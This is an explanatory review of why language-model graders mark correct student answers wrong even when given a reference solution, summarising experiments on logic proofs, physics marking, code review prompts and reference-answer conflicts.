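# Language models that mark correct student answers wrong even when given the solution: failure modes and tests before classroom use

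## What it means for a checker to reject a correct answer

Automated marking is the use of computer programs to judge student work. For decades these programs followed fixed rules. Schools, universities and makers of learning software now also use large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can read and write ordinary prose. A language model used this way is called a checker. It receives a student's answer and a solution supplied by the teacher, and judges whether the answer is correct.

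Checkers sometimes mark a correct answer wrong even when they have the solution. This mistake is called a false rejection, and marking a wrong answer correct is called a false acceptance. Most published measurements of either mistake are for models from 2024 to early 2026, which newer models have since overtaken, so a rate from one study may not apply to a product a school buys today.

### From question to verdict

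Rori, a free maths tutor that students in several African countries use through WhatsApp, provides a very simple example of the task. In *Learning to Love LLMs for Answer Interpretation*, Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the question, the expected answer and what the student had typed for each answer. For the question 1/5 × 2/3 = _/15, the expected answer was 2. The researchers told the model that students may write a correct answer in various acceptable ways, and asked it to decide whether the submission solved the problem or was equivalent to the expected answer. In the plainest version, the model could reply only "yes" or "no". In another, it wrote out its reasoning before giving the verdict.

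Most classroom systems return feedback along with the verdict, such as an explanation, a hint or a correction. A checker may judge an answer correctly and then explain it badly, but the verdict usually decides what happens next. In Rori, a student marked wrong gets a hint and a second try, then sees a worked solution if marked wrong again. A false rejection therefore sends a student back to a problem they have already solved.

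The reference solution, which the teacher supplies, can take several forms. The simplest is a final value, like the 2 above, which fixes the answer but leaves the method open. A worked solution adds one route to that value, but it does not show which of its lines any correct answer must contain and which merely reflect the author's habits. The statistics lecturers in *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) supplied template solutions of this sort. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) compared how the model marked physics answers when given no solution, the official solution, a false solution, and specimen answers that had already been marked.

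A rubric lists the criteria for which marks are given. Verbeken, Algaba and colleagues (2026) used a solution key and a separate rubric-style grading key for short handwritten university maths tests. In some subjects, a single model answer makes little sense. Two good database designs can differ in their names, level of detail and overall arrangement, so *An Educator-Guided LLM Pedagogical Agent for Scaffolded Feedback in Conceptual Database Design* (2026) has the model compare student diagrams with the teacher's requirements instead.

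The most complete reference would be a list of every acceptable answer. Formal logic is one of the few fields where someone can write such a list. In *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest*, Yasir, Li and colleagues (2026) used a computer to enumerate every state that a proof could reach for 32 problems, given a closed set of 15 inference rules. Such a list is often impractical for open-ended questions, as *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025) notes of a bioinformatics course, so the model has to make the final judgment.

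Exam boards combine all of these in their mark schemes. AQA's *GCSE Mathematics 8300/1F Foundation Tier Paper 1 Non-Calculator Mark scheme* (2024) is for an exam that pupils in England usually sit at 16. It gives final values, several worked methods and a mark for each step, plus general rules for answers its writers did not foresee. Those rules tell examiners to credit any valid method, even if it isn't listed, and to ask a senior examiner when in doubt. AQA calls the scheme a working document, which examiners extend after reading students' scripts. Professional writers of reference solutions therefore expect them to be incomplete. A checker typically receives the document but can't consult a senior examiner about answers it doesn't cover.

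### Four kinds of correct answer

One question from that AQA paper can illustrate all four. Students essentially have to find the price of six bags at 55p each with 10% off. Suppose the reference solution is 55 × 6 = 330, then 330 − 33 = 297, so £2.97.

A student who writes £2.97 has given an answer identical to the reference, which any program can confirm. A student who writes 297p has given the same amount in an equivalent form. A third student takes the discount off one bag first (55 − 5.5 = 49.5) and then multiplies by six. This is a valid alternative method, but the line "49.5" appears nowhere in the reference. AQA lists this method and a stranger one, in which the student takes 10% off the number of bags and works out 5.4 × 55. Finally, a student might add 55 six times, find 5% of the total, double it and subtract. This work is valid but longer than needed, and a teacher may well want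 to suggest a quicker method.

Papers define these categories differently. Yasir and colleagues call a proof step "optimal" if it brings the conclusion one step nearer, and "valid-alternative" if it follows from the rules but brings the conclusion no nearer. Despite its name, the second category covers steps that make a proof longer than needed.

Evaluators sometimes have to decide what counts as correct, and their decision affects the number of false rejections. Some questions require the answer in a particular form. Where the AQA paper requires a mixed number, "1.5 = 1½" earns the mark and "1½ = 1.5" does not, because the second student ends on a decimal. A student can also reach the right answer and then lose a mark by adding an error. On another question, "9/16" gets two marks, but "9/16 = 3/4" gets only one. A checker that withholds full marks in these cases is following the mark scheme.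 AQA also gives "follow through" marks for correct working after an earlier slip, which a verdict of correct or incorrect cannot record.

The Rori records contain harder cases. For the blank in 1/5 × 2/3 = _/15, one student typed 2/15, the whole fraction instead of the missing number. Rori's own program marked it wrong, but the human reviewers marked it correct. Another student, asked for 3² + 3¹, typed "=6+6 =12". The expected answer was 12 and the reviewers accepted it. GPT-4o, which had to reason step by step, rejected it on the ground that 6 + 6 is not how one works out the sum. That is a false rejection if only the final answer counts, but it is defensible if the working counts too. AQA tells examiners to give the benefit of the doubt when they are unsure whether a method was wrong, and to penalise it when they are sure. A school can count the working or only the final answer, but it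 has to choose before anyone counts the checker's errors.

### Checking before language models

Programs that mark typed answers go back to the 1960s. On PLATO, a teaching system at the University of Illinois, the author of a lesson listed the words an answer had to contain, their synonyms, and the words a student might add without making it wrong. The program accepted small spelling mistakes. A single pattern could accept both "it is a right triangle" and "rt triangle", but it would reject "a triangle with a right angle", which is just as correct.

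Later rule-based checkers for mathematics use algebra instead of word lists. One example is STACK, a system for online maths questions. STACK's *Equivalence answer tests* explains that the system's most common comparison subtracts the teacher's expression from the student's, simplifies, and accepts the answer if the result is zero. Wording no longer matters, but teachers have to specify which sense of "equivalent" they want. The strictest comparison requires the same expression written the same way. In the results listed in STACK's *CasEqual*, it gives 0.5 no marks against 1/2, while recording that the two are algebraically equal. STACK's *Rules-based answer tests* describes an intermediate comparison, which accepts b + a for a + b but not x + x for 2x. A teacher who picks too strict a comparison causes false rejections even when no language model is involved.

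Computer algebra can also fail to recognize equivalent answers. In examples from STACK's documentation, the general test does not match 452 with 4.52 × 10² because of how computers store decimals, and the program cannot sufficiently simplify an expression with nested cube roots that equals exactly 2. The tests are more limited for worked solutions, and they cannot assess written explanations at all. STACK can confirm that every line of a student's algebra is equivalent to the others, but STACK's *Equivalence assessment* states that these tests do not account for step size or check whether the student worked in a sensible order.

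Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), exact text matching rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Reviewers of Rori's program, which combined text rules with some language processing, found 1,186 correct answers that it had rejected and no wrong answers that it had accepted.

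Teachers and developers turned to language models in large part to reduce these false rejections. A model can find the answer inside "is 2", follow a method that nobody wrote down in advance, and read a paragraph of explanation, without an author preparing patterns for every question. But a model judges answers instead of matching them to fixed patterns, and it can misjudge them by rejecting correct answers or accepting wrong ones.

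### Counting the errors

Every verdict falls into one of four cells. The counts below are for an invented but plausible case with 1,000 answers, 800 of them correct, and a checker that rejects 5% of the correct answers and accepts 10% of the wrong ones.

| | Verdict "correct" | Verdict "incorrect" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 760 | 40 (false rejections) | 800 |
| Answer is wrong | 20 (false acceptances) | 180 | 200 |
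| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

The false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that the checker marks wrong, here 40 out of 800, or 5%. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it marks correct, here 20 out of 200, or 10%. The two rates have different denominators, and neither can be calculated from the other.

Accuracy, the figure that papers and vendors most often quote, combines the two kinds of error. This checker accepts 760 correct answers and rejects 180 wrong ones, so 940 of its 1,000 verdicts are right, an accuracy of 94%. Yet of the 220 answers it marks "incorrect", 40 are correct, which is 18%.

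Medicine has known this problem for a long time. The statisticians Altman and Bland (1994), in *Diagnostic tests 2*, pointed out that a test's error rates among the sick and among the healthy do not give the probability that a particular result is right. For that one has to start from the results and ask how many of them are correct, and the answer depends on how common the disease is. With a checker, it depends on how common mistakes are in the class. If $p$ is the share of answers that are correct, $r$ the false rejection rate and $a$ the false acceptance rate, then the share of "incorrect" verdicts that fall on correct work is

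$$\frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)(1-a)}.$$

Here is the same checker, with the same two error rates, in a weaker class and in two stronger ones:

| Correct answers per 1,000 | False rejections | Wrong answers rejected | "Incorrect" verdicts that fall on correct work | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25 | 450 | 5% | 92.5% |
| 800 | 40 | 180 | 18% | 94% |
| 900 | 45 | 90 | 33% | 94.5% |
| 960 | 48 | 36 | 57% | 94.8% |

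Accuracy rises slightly from row to row, but the "incorrect" verdicts become less reliable. Once about 95% of the answers are correct, most "incorrect" verdicts are wrong, and for a student who gets everything right, all of them are. The table assumes that error rates are the same in every class, which may not be true. If stronger students use more unusual methods and the checker misjudges those, "incorrect" verdicts in a strong class are even less reliable than the table shows.

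### Why "false positive" can mean either error

Papers name these errors differently depending on what they treat as the "positive" case, so a reader who skims can easily confuse them. Henkel and colleagues count a correct answer as positive, so a false rejection is a "false negative". *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) uses the same term when a model marks a correct program as failing its requirements.

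Other papers treat a detected mistake as the positive case, the way a medical test is positive when it finds a disease, so the names swap. In *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026), a "false positive" is a correct database query that the model flags as defective. DeepSeek-R1 (70b) made this error in 47% of 15 cases, and o3-mini never did. *Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise uses "true positive" for a wrong answer that the system catches. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) uses "false positive" differently, for a right final answer that rests on invalid reasoning, close to the "=6+6 =12" case.

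Some papers use plainer terms. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) uses "false rejection" for cases where a model answers NO to a correct program. Yasir and colleagues use "over-rejection" and "over-validation", but their over-rejection rate covers only valid-alternative steps, not optimal ones, so it is not a false rejection rate for all correct work. When a paper reports "recall" for correct answers, the false rejection rate is one minus that recall.

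A false positive rate may not show how often a model rejects correct programs, because it depends on which programs were tested. *Exploring the Responses of Large Language Models to Beginner Programmers' Help Requests* (2023) found that GPT-3.5 reported nonexistent problems in 72 of 150 help requests (48%), and calls these false positives. But most of the students' programs had real faults, so the 48% is weak evidence of how often the model would reject a program that works.

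## Experiments that vary how much of the solution the checker sees

An obvious remedy for false rejections is to show the checker more of the solution. Several groups have tested this by keeping the student's answer fixed, changing what the checker reads, and counting the verdicts. The results depend heavily on how closely the correct student answers resemble the solution.

### An early success

In *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors*, Daheim, Macina and colleagues (2024) found that models were better at identifying correct solutions when given a reference solution. They asked models whether solutions to school word problems were correct and scored the verdicts with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a model marks correct answers wrong or wrong answers correct. On correct solutions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.66 without a reference solution and 0.97 with one,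 while Meta's Llama 3 70B scored 0.74 without and 0.90 with.

But the correct solutions in this experiment were paraphrases of the reference solutions. The researchers started with about 1,000 wrong solutions that GPT-3.5 had produced, and balanced them with correct ones by having a model rewrite the reference solutions in a student's voice. Every correct answer therefore used the same method as the reference solution. In the example of the six bags at 55p, this is like never testing the checker on a student who took the discount off one bag first. A model could do well just by comparing the two texts, so for correct answers, the measured gain applies only to those that follow the reference method.

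### 516 half-finished proofs

The logic study by Yasir and colleagues has a complete list of valid steps and does test valid alternatives. The researchers took 516 half-finished proofs from the logs of a tutoring system used in a discrete mathematics course at a large US university in 2023. Each half-finished proof, or proof state, consists of the premises, the statements derived so far and the conclusion to reach.

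The logs didn't record how students reasoned, so language models stood in for the students. Each of seven models proposed a next step for all 516 states, named the rule and the earlier statements it relied on, and explained its choice. Each model then assessed its own steps three times, given a different amount of the solution each time. This produced 10,836 pairs of a step and its feedback (516 × 7 × 3).

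One of the paper's proof states has these premises, where ¬ means "not", ∨ "or", ∧ "and", and → "if … then":

- (¬K ∨ L) → (M ∧ N)
- K → O
- ¬O

The student has to prove N. So far they have derived ¬K (if K were true, O would be too), then ¬K ∨ L (which is true whenever ¬K is), then M ∧ N (from the first premise). The only remaining step is to derive N from M ∧ N by a rule called Simplification, since N is true if M and N are both true.

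In this state, N by Simplification is "optimal", and M, also by Simplification, is a "valid alternative" that doesn't help finish the proof. The third label, "incorrect", applies to ¬M because nothing derived so far supports it. A student who writes N but names a rule that doesn't apply to M ∧ N also gets "incorrect", since the researchers require the right justification as well as the right statement. A program assigned the labels by looking up each step in a graph whose points are proof states and whose links are single valid inferences.

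In the "Peer" condition, the checker read only the optimal next step (here, N). In the "Teacher" condition, it read the full derivation of that step (derive N from M ∧ N using Simplification). In the "Judge" condition, it read the full derivation and the Peer's feedback. In every condition, it had to choose a label and write two or three sentences of feedback without giving the answer away.

### Lenient models and strict ones

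All seven models recognised optimal steps almost perfectly, with F1 between 0.94 and 0.99. These are the steps that match the solution in front of the checker. On everything else the models did much worse, and in different directions:

| Model | Valid alternatives rejected | Wrong steps accepted | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13% | 71% | 83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 69% | 86 |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 54% | 81 |
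| GPT-4.1 | 39% | 29% | 67 |
| o3 | 41% | 30% | 70 |
| Qwen3 32B | 55% | 28% | 83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 6% | 98 |

The last column, which adds the unrounded rates, gives a rough idea of whether a model could distinguish valid alternatives from wrong steps at all. A checker that ignored the step's content and rejected 91% of non-matching steps at random would reject 91% of the valid alternatives and accept 9% of the wrong steps, for a sum of 100. Llama's sum of 98 is barely better. Gemini rejected only 13% of the valid alternatives, but it also accepted 71% of the wrong steps, so it was mostly lenient. GPT-4.1 and o3 were the best at distinguishing the two, but they still rejected about two in five valid alternatives.

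Of all the models' steps, about 1,190 were optimal and 820 were valid alternatives. With that mix, a checker that rejected 39% of the alternatives and none of the optimal steps would wrongly reject about 16% of all correct steps. The rate would be lower in a class where nearly everyone uses the taught method, but the rejected steps would come from the few students who don't.

Showing the models more of the solution made almost no difference to their scores. The choice of model explained over 95% of the variance in the scores, while what the model was shown explained under 1%. The second figure is small partly because the models differ so much from one another, but the averages also barely changed. Mean F1 on valid alternatives across the seven models was 0.52 with only the next step, 0.50 with the full derivation, and 0.52 with the Peer's feedback added. Scores did change for a few models.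 Qwen's F1, for example, fell from 0.58 to 0.42 with the full derivation, which is more than the paper's margin of 5 to 8 points.

Difficulty doesn't explain the rejections either. The valid alternatives that models rejected were, if anything, simpler than the ones they accepted (averaging 2.97 against 3.62 on the researchers' complexity scale), though this difference could be due to chance. Rejections were most common when the conclusion was at most two steps away. In their written feedback, Teacher and Judge often steered students with valid steps back towards the supplied one. This pattern would make sense if the checker mainly compares the student's step with the one it was shown and treats a difference as a mistake.

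### Is the limit in the model or in the information?

Yasir and colleagues conclude that the failures suggest "architectural rather than informational limits". If so, writing better answer keys would not help, but this claim about the cause goes well beyond what the experiment can support. They recommend leaving the diagnosis to a program with a graph of valid steps and using language models for the conversation around it, which is sensible where such a graph exists.

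The main problem is that the extra information did little to show whether a student's step was valid. Suppose a student offers M in the proof above. The Peer is told that the best step is N, and the Teacher is also told how to derive N. Neither fact helps determine whether M follows from M ∧ N. A list of all valid next steps would settle it, and the researchers had this list in their graph but never showed it to a model. So the extra context would probably have had little effect whatever the models' limits were.

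The experiment also gave every checker at least the optimal step, so it can't show whether that step prevented false rejections, caused them or did neither.

The spread between models also weakens the architectural explanation. All seven are large language models of broadly similar design, yet they rejected between 13% and 91% of valid alternatives. A gap that large seems more likely to come from differences in training, or in how strictly each model follows its instructions, which included looking for errors. The researchers expect that further training on the task may help.

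The comparison between models is unreliable because each model judged steps it had proposed itself, so the sets differed. The simulated students had also been told to find the single best step, so their valid alternatives were failed attempts at that step. A real student may choose another method on purpose and explain it well. The models are old too; Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024.

The labels also need some caution. In the state that the paper uses to illustrate the conditions, the premises contradict each other, and the student has already derived both S → Y and ¬(S → Y). The student can reach the conclusion, Y, in two more steps. The tutor's Addition rule lets a student join any statement to a true one with "or", which gives (S → Y) ∨ Y, and Y then follows from ¬(S → Y). The supplied "optimal" step, ¬(¬S ∨ Y), doesn't shorten that route, so by the paper's own definition it is a valid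 alternative. Confusing these two labels wouldn't make a false rejection fair, because both are for valid steps. But the preprint shows other signs of haste. Its counts of proof states by level add up to 487 instead of 516, and one sentence still has placeholder letters where the statistics should be.

The results support only the narrower finding that, for these models, telling the checker how to derive the expected step didn't help it recognise a different step.

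### With a solution and without one

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 mark answers to 1,151 physics questions from English school exams and university textbooks, first without the official solution and then with it. They compared the models' marks with those of three human markers.

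When the researchers averaged the five models' marks, giving the models the solution reduced the typical error from 12.7% of the available marks to 8.3%. The entire improvement came from answers that were wrong or incomplete. For the 652 answers that the human markers gave full marks, the error was 7.9% without the solution and 8.4% with it.

The cases where all five models agreed but contradicted the humans show the same split. When the models were given the solution, the number of answers they unanimously gave full marks but the humans had given zero fell from 13 to 2. The number of fully correct answers they unanimously gave zero rose from 9 to 12. In one such case, the answer key had 9.4 yards and the models gave 9.361 a zero.

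The researchers' explanation is convincing. A wrong answer often looks plausible until the checker has the right number to compare it with. The key doesn't help a correct answer in an unexpected form, and the checker may mark that answer wrong for not matching it. However, the rise from 9 to 12 is only three questions, and the instructions changed along with the key. When the prompt included a solution, it told the models to be strict about what earned credit, but also to credit an alternative method if it was clearly correct. GPT-3.5 wrote all the answers, so the test didn't include the odder methods that real students use.

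*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) supports the first half of that explanation. It includes a manual check of the 20 proofs with the largest disagreements over the score, and 80% of them were well presented but fundamentally wrong. Reference solutions seem to help a grader recognize that a proof is wrong even when it is fluently written.

Outside education, adding a reference has increased false alarms on correct work much more. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a model looked for errors in summaries of articles. It flagged 31% of the correct sentences as wrong when it had only the article, and 70% when it also had a good human-written summary. The added summary also helped it catch more of the real errors, 93% instead of 84%. A summary includes only a few of an article's facts, so a correct sentence may have no counterpart in the reference. On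 a task with a single gold answer, the false alarm rate was only 4.4%, but the paper notes that this is easy to reach because a correct answer there just repeats the reference.

This fits the difference between the 2024 word problems and the logic proofs. Giving the checker a reference solution makes it less likely to mark correct work wrong when that work resembles the reference, but can make it more likely to do so when the work differs.

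Software is an exception. *SWE-Cycle* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that fix faults in programs, compared evaluations with and without a reference fix. The reference barely changed how often the evaluator rejected correct fixes (0.3% with it, 0.2% without) and reduced how often it accepted wrong ones (8.7% with it, 14.3% without). In one case, the evaluator wrongly rejected a working fix because of leftover markers in a test file, but when given the reference, it recognised that the fix did the same job as the official one. Correct programs can differ a lot from one another, so these results show that a reference doesn't have to make a checker reject correct solutions that differ from it.

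*Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest test on worked mathematics, though it is small. It gave models 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions to maths problems, which they judged using either their own solution or a verified one. The paper is inconsistent about which of its two error columns counts rejected correct solutions, but it is most likely the "false negatives", because these rise to as many as 44 when the supplied solution is wrong. On that reading, the verified solution reduced false rejections from 14 to 7 out of 50 for Gemma 3 27B, from 11 to 9 for Qwen3 32B, and from 9 to 8 for a model described only as state of the art.

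The verified solution was most helpful to Gemma, whose own solutions were right only 67% of the time. The strongest model, which solved 93% of the problems unaided, gained almost nothing from it. Some of the remaining rejections may be fair, since Han and colleagues point out that a solution can reach the right answer through a guess or flawed reasoning. Even so, rejections stayed well above zero for all three models when they were given the verified solution.

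### Lining up the student's steps with the teacher's

If a checker makes mistakes when comparing two differently built solutions, making them more alike first might help. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tried this on a related task, in which six models had to give the number of the first wrong step in a student's solution. Besides the student's solution, the model saw either nothing, the reference solution, or a corrected version of the student's work. The same model had written the corrected version earlier, with the reference solution available and instructions to change only what was wrong.

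In one example, a problem about kitchens on a space station, the reference solution takes three steps. The student took six, introduced an unknown x, and didn't reach an intermediate value that matched the reference until the fourth step. The corrected version keeps the x, and the missing calculation is easy to see.

These figures are how often each of five models located the first mistake in the 1,002 wrong solutions that Daheim and colleagues had collected for grade-school problems. Random guessing would find it 18% of the time.

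| Model | No solution | Reference solution | Student's work, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 43% | 50% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 50% | 62% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 64% | 65% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 55% | 64% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 45% | 30% | 19% |

Even with the full solution, GPT-4o missed more than a third of the mistakes in primary-school arithmetic. On harder problems it found 39%, 44% and 49% of the mistakes. When the researchers analysed what predicted success, the most important factor was the similarity between the reference solution and the student's work up to the mistake, at 18%, while the model's ability to solve the problem itself hardly mattered, at 1%.

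Qwen2.5-Math is good at solving these problems, but its corrections often left the student's mistake in place and made up later steps to reach the right final answer. When given corrections like these, it located fewer mistakes than it did with no help.

All the student work in this experiment was wrong, and the prompt gave the model no way to answer "there is no mistake". The results therefore show how poorly these models used a reference, but they do not measure how often the models would reject correct work. They are also evidence against the architectural interpretation of the logic study, because the form of the information made a large difference to the same model's performance. Llama 3 70B improved by almost 12 points when the reference followed the student's route.

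Srivatsa and colleagues did not test the rewriting step on correct but unusual solutions. The step should return such a solution unchanged, giving the checker a perfect match. But a model might "correct" things that were fine, and each needless change would then look like a mistake by the student.

Daheim and colleagues had tried to line the steps up with an algorithm instead. They adapted Needleman–Wunsch, a method for finding the best overall match between two sequences. A language model turns each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the similarity $s_{ij}$ measures how close step $i$ of the reference is to step $j$ of the student's work. The algorithm then fills in a table of scores, starting from the first steps:

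$$F_{i,j} = \begin{cases} F_{i-1,j-1} + s_{ij} & \text{if } s_{ij} \ge t \\ \max\left(F_{i-1,j-1} + s_{ij} - 1,\; F_{i-1,j} + c,\; F_{i,j-1} + c\right) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If two steps are at least as similar as the threshold $t$, the algorithm pairs them. If not, it takes the best of three options: pair them anyway at a penalty of 1, skip the reference step, or skip the student step. Each skip adds $c$, a small negative number, to the score. The algorithm then traces the best scores back through the table to list matching steps, missing steps (in the reference only) and additional steps (in the student's work only). The tutor model receives this list before it replies.

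Measured against 30 alignments made by hand, the best version of the algorithm was right 61% of the time, and a version that used random similarity scores was right 44% of the time. Better similarity scores would fix only part of the problem. For example, a student might calculate 55 − 5.5 = 49.5 and then 49.5 × 6 = 297. At best, the algorithm pairs the student's second line with the teacher's line that also ends in 297. It then reports the teacher's first line, 55 × 6 = 330, as missing and the student's 49.5 as additional. A student who forgot a step and wrote something irrelevant would get the same report. Alignment did help with wrong solutions. Teachers judged 60% of GPT-3.5's replies correct when it had the algorithm's list, and 37.5% when it didn't. For correct work by another route, the list contains many differences and doesn't indicate that they are harmless.

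### Adding a second checker

Another common idea is to have a second model review the first one's feedback. *When Verification Hurts* (Yasir, Tithi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the same 516 proof states with the same seven models. A simulated student proposed a step, read feedback and tried again. The feedback came from an agent that knew only the optimal next step, an agent that knew the step's full derivation, or a second checker that had the full derivation and reviewed the first agent's feedback.

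The table gives the share of optimal steps before and after feedback. The first column shows how often the first agent could name the rule behind the correct step, which the researchers used as their measure of its reliability.

| Model | First agent names the right rule | Before feedback | Next step only | Full derivation | Second checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25% | 18% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
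| Mistral Large | 55% | 24% | 38% | 42% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58% | 21% | 43% | 61% | 75% |
| o3 | 60% | 25% | 48% | 61% | 76% |
| Qwen3 32B | 70% | 46% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 56% | 77% | 84% | 80% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86% | 53% | 74% | 79% | 73% |

Yasir and colleagues conclude from this that a second checker helps when the first feedback is under 70% accurate, but lowers accuracy by 4 to 6 points when it is over 85%. The gains for the weaker agents are large. But the loss of 4 to 6 points is relative to a single agent with the full derivation. Compared with the feedback it was reviewing, the second checker lowered Gemini's accuracy by only 1 point and raised DeepSeek's by 3. Two models are also very few to base a threshold on.

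A further test separates the effect of the review from that of the extra information. The researchers had the second checker review feedback from an agent that already knew the full derivation, so both had seen the same solution. Only DeepSeek improved, by 4 points. For every other model, the review made no difference or did harm. Much of the benefit in the table may therefore come from using an agent that has the full solution, which doesn't require a second agent.

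More importantly for false rejections, the study scored the student's next attempt rather than the checker's verdict, and counted only optimal steps as successes. If a student offers a valid alternative and the checker wrongly calls it a mistake, the score goes up when the student switches to the expected step. If the checker accepts the alternative and the student keeps it, the score doesn't change. A checker that pushed every student toward the expected steps would therefore score very well.

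The verdicts in the May study are better evidence, and they show no general benefit. From the Peer to the Judge, F1 on valid alternatives rose from 0.03 to 0.17 for Llama and fell from 0.55 to 0.49 for GPT-4.1, and the average did not change. The Judge also tended to repeat the Peer's errors. In one case, the Peer's feedback praised a student for a double negation that the rules don't allow. The Judge had the full derivation, but its feedback called the same step "a good attempt" and suggested another rule without identifying the error.

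## Experiments on what pulls the verdict away from the supplied solution

Checkers are most likely to reject correct answers that differ from the reference solution, but they sometimes reject answers that match it too. Researchers have proposed several causes. The instructions may push the model to look for faults, the model's own answer may differ from the teacher's, the answer key may be wrong, or the model may give a verdict before comparing the answer with the solution. Only one of the experiments below used real exam scripts. The others used computer programs or answers written by language models, so we can only infer that most of these causes apply to students' work.

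### Prompts that ask for mistakes

Asking a model to explain and correct a student's mistakes can lead it to report mistakes that aren't there. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested this on short programming tasks. They gave five models a written requirement and a program that either met it or contained a bug. A verdict-only prompt asked whether the program met the requirement, yes or no. A second prompt also asked for a brief explanation. An explain-and-fix prompt told the model to explain any "no" answer and then correct the program.

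On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 Python tasks, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct programs with the verdict-only prompt, 59% when it also had to explain, and 73% when it had to explain and fix. The share of buggy programs it accepted fell from 2.4% with the first prompt to zero with the last. Because it already rejected nearly all the buggy programs with the verdict-only prompt, nearly all of the additional rejections were of correct programs.

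The explain-and-fix prompt requires further work only if the model answers no, which may suggest that the program has a fault. Jin and Chen sorted the reasons given in 4,190 wrongful rejections. In 48% the model claimed an error in the program's logic, often without naming an input on which the program would fail, and in 14% it added a requirement that was not in the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare. The request for a fix seems to matter more than the request for an explanation, at least for some models. Mistral Small rejected 36% of the correct HumanEval programs with the verdict-only prompt, 31% when it also had to explain, and 49% when it also had to supply a fix.

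The absolute rates are unreliable. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, an earlier paper by the same two researchers, GPT-4o rejected 48% of the correct HumanEval programs with the verdict-only prompt, compared with 26% in the later paper. Some of the programs labeled correct were also faulty, so rejecting those would be fair.

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* addresses both problems by repeating the experiment in November 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and first removing programs that failed stronger tests. The models rejected 10.6% of the remaining correct programs with the verdict-only prompt and 16.0% with the explain-and-fix prompt, and the rate rose for all six. Of 2,537 pairs of verdicts by the same model on the same correct program, 158 changed from acceptance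 to rejection under the explain-and-fix prompt and only 22 changed the other way, a difference too large to be chance. After another round of label corrections, the rates were 3.7% and 5.9%.

The effect is real but much smaller than originally reported. Stronger models may be less prone to it, since the rise was 1.9 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 7.8 points for the smaller Haiku. The models, their settings and how the researcher accessed them all changed between the two studies, so the improvement can't be attributed to the models alone.

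The replication also ran the fixes. The six models rejected correct Python programs 195 times, and in 39 of these cases the "fixed" program gave the same output as the original on every generated input. Across Python and Java, 17.5% of the fixes to programs labelled correct either failed the tests or didn't run, so a student who followed one of them would replace a right answer with a wrong one.

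These models had only the requirement, and a reference solution might have restrained them. The closest experiment with student work is *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026), in which 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, marked two computer science exams. Adding a short preamble that described the model as a strict grader raised the mean absolute error to 8 or more for 14 of the 17, beyond the range that the paper counts as grading, and three of them stopped giving marks altogether.

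That error measures how far the models' marks were from the human marks, whether higher or lower. Harsh marking is the most likely explanation, but some of the models may have failed to handle the changed instructions, as the three that stopped marking evidently did. Training greatly reduced the effect of harsh wording, which shifted the error by at most 0.32 after Habibullah and colleagues fine-tuned five small models on about 3,900 marked answers.

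A teacher can also write the opposite instruction. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) prints the grading prompt for a university course on economics and computing. The prompt for OpenAI's o3-mini includes the instruction that a student's solution need not match the sample solution, and repeats it in capital letters. This is a sensible precaution, but testing whether it works would require marking the same scripts with and without it.

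### When the model would have answered differently

A checker could usually attempt the question itself. If its answer differs from the teacher's, its verdict might follow either one. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) created this conflict on purpose. The researchers took questions from four public collections, replaced the true reference answer with a false one, and had GPT-4o write a sentence to match each answer. For a question about what Iceland is made up of, the true reference is "volcanoes" and the false one is "glaciers". Thirteen models then judged both sentences against the false reference. A model that follows the reference should accept the sentence about glaciers and reject the one about volcanoes.

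The table gives results for about 1,000 science questions. The researchers took each false reference at random from the answers to other questions. A model that always followed the reference it was given would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second.

| Model | Rejects answers that match the false reference | Rejects true answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 86% |
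| GPT-4.1 | 68% | 81% |
| Qwen3 30B | 85% | 84% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 6% | 75% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning version | 7% | 24% |
| GPT-5 | 1% | 92% |

GPT-4o accepted 96% of the answers that matched the reference when the reference was true. When the reference was false, it rejected 86% of the matching answers, even though the comparison was just as easy.

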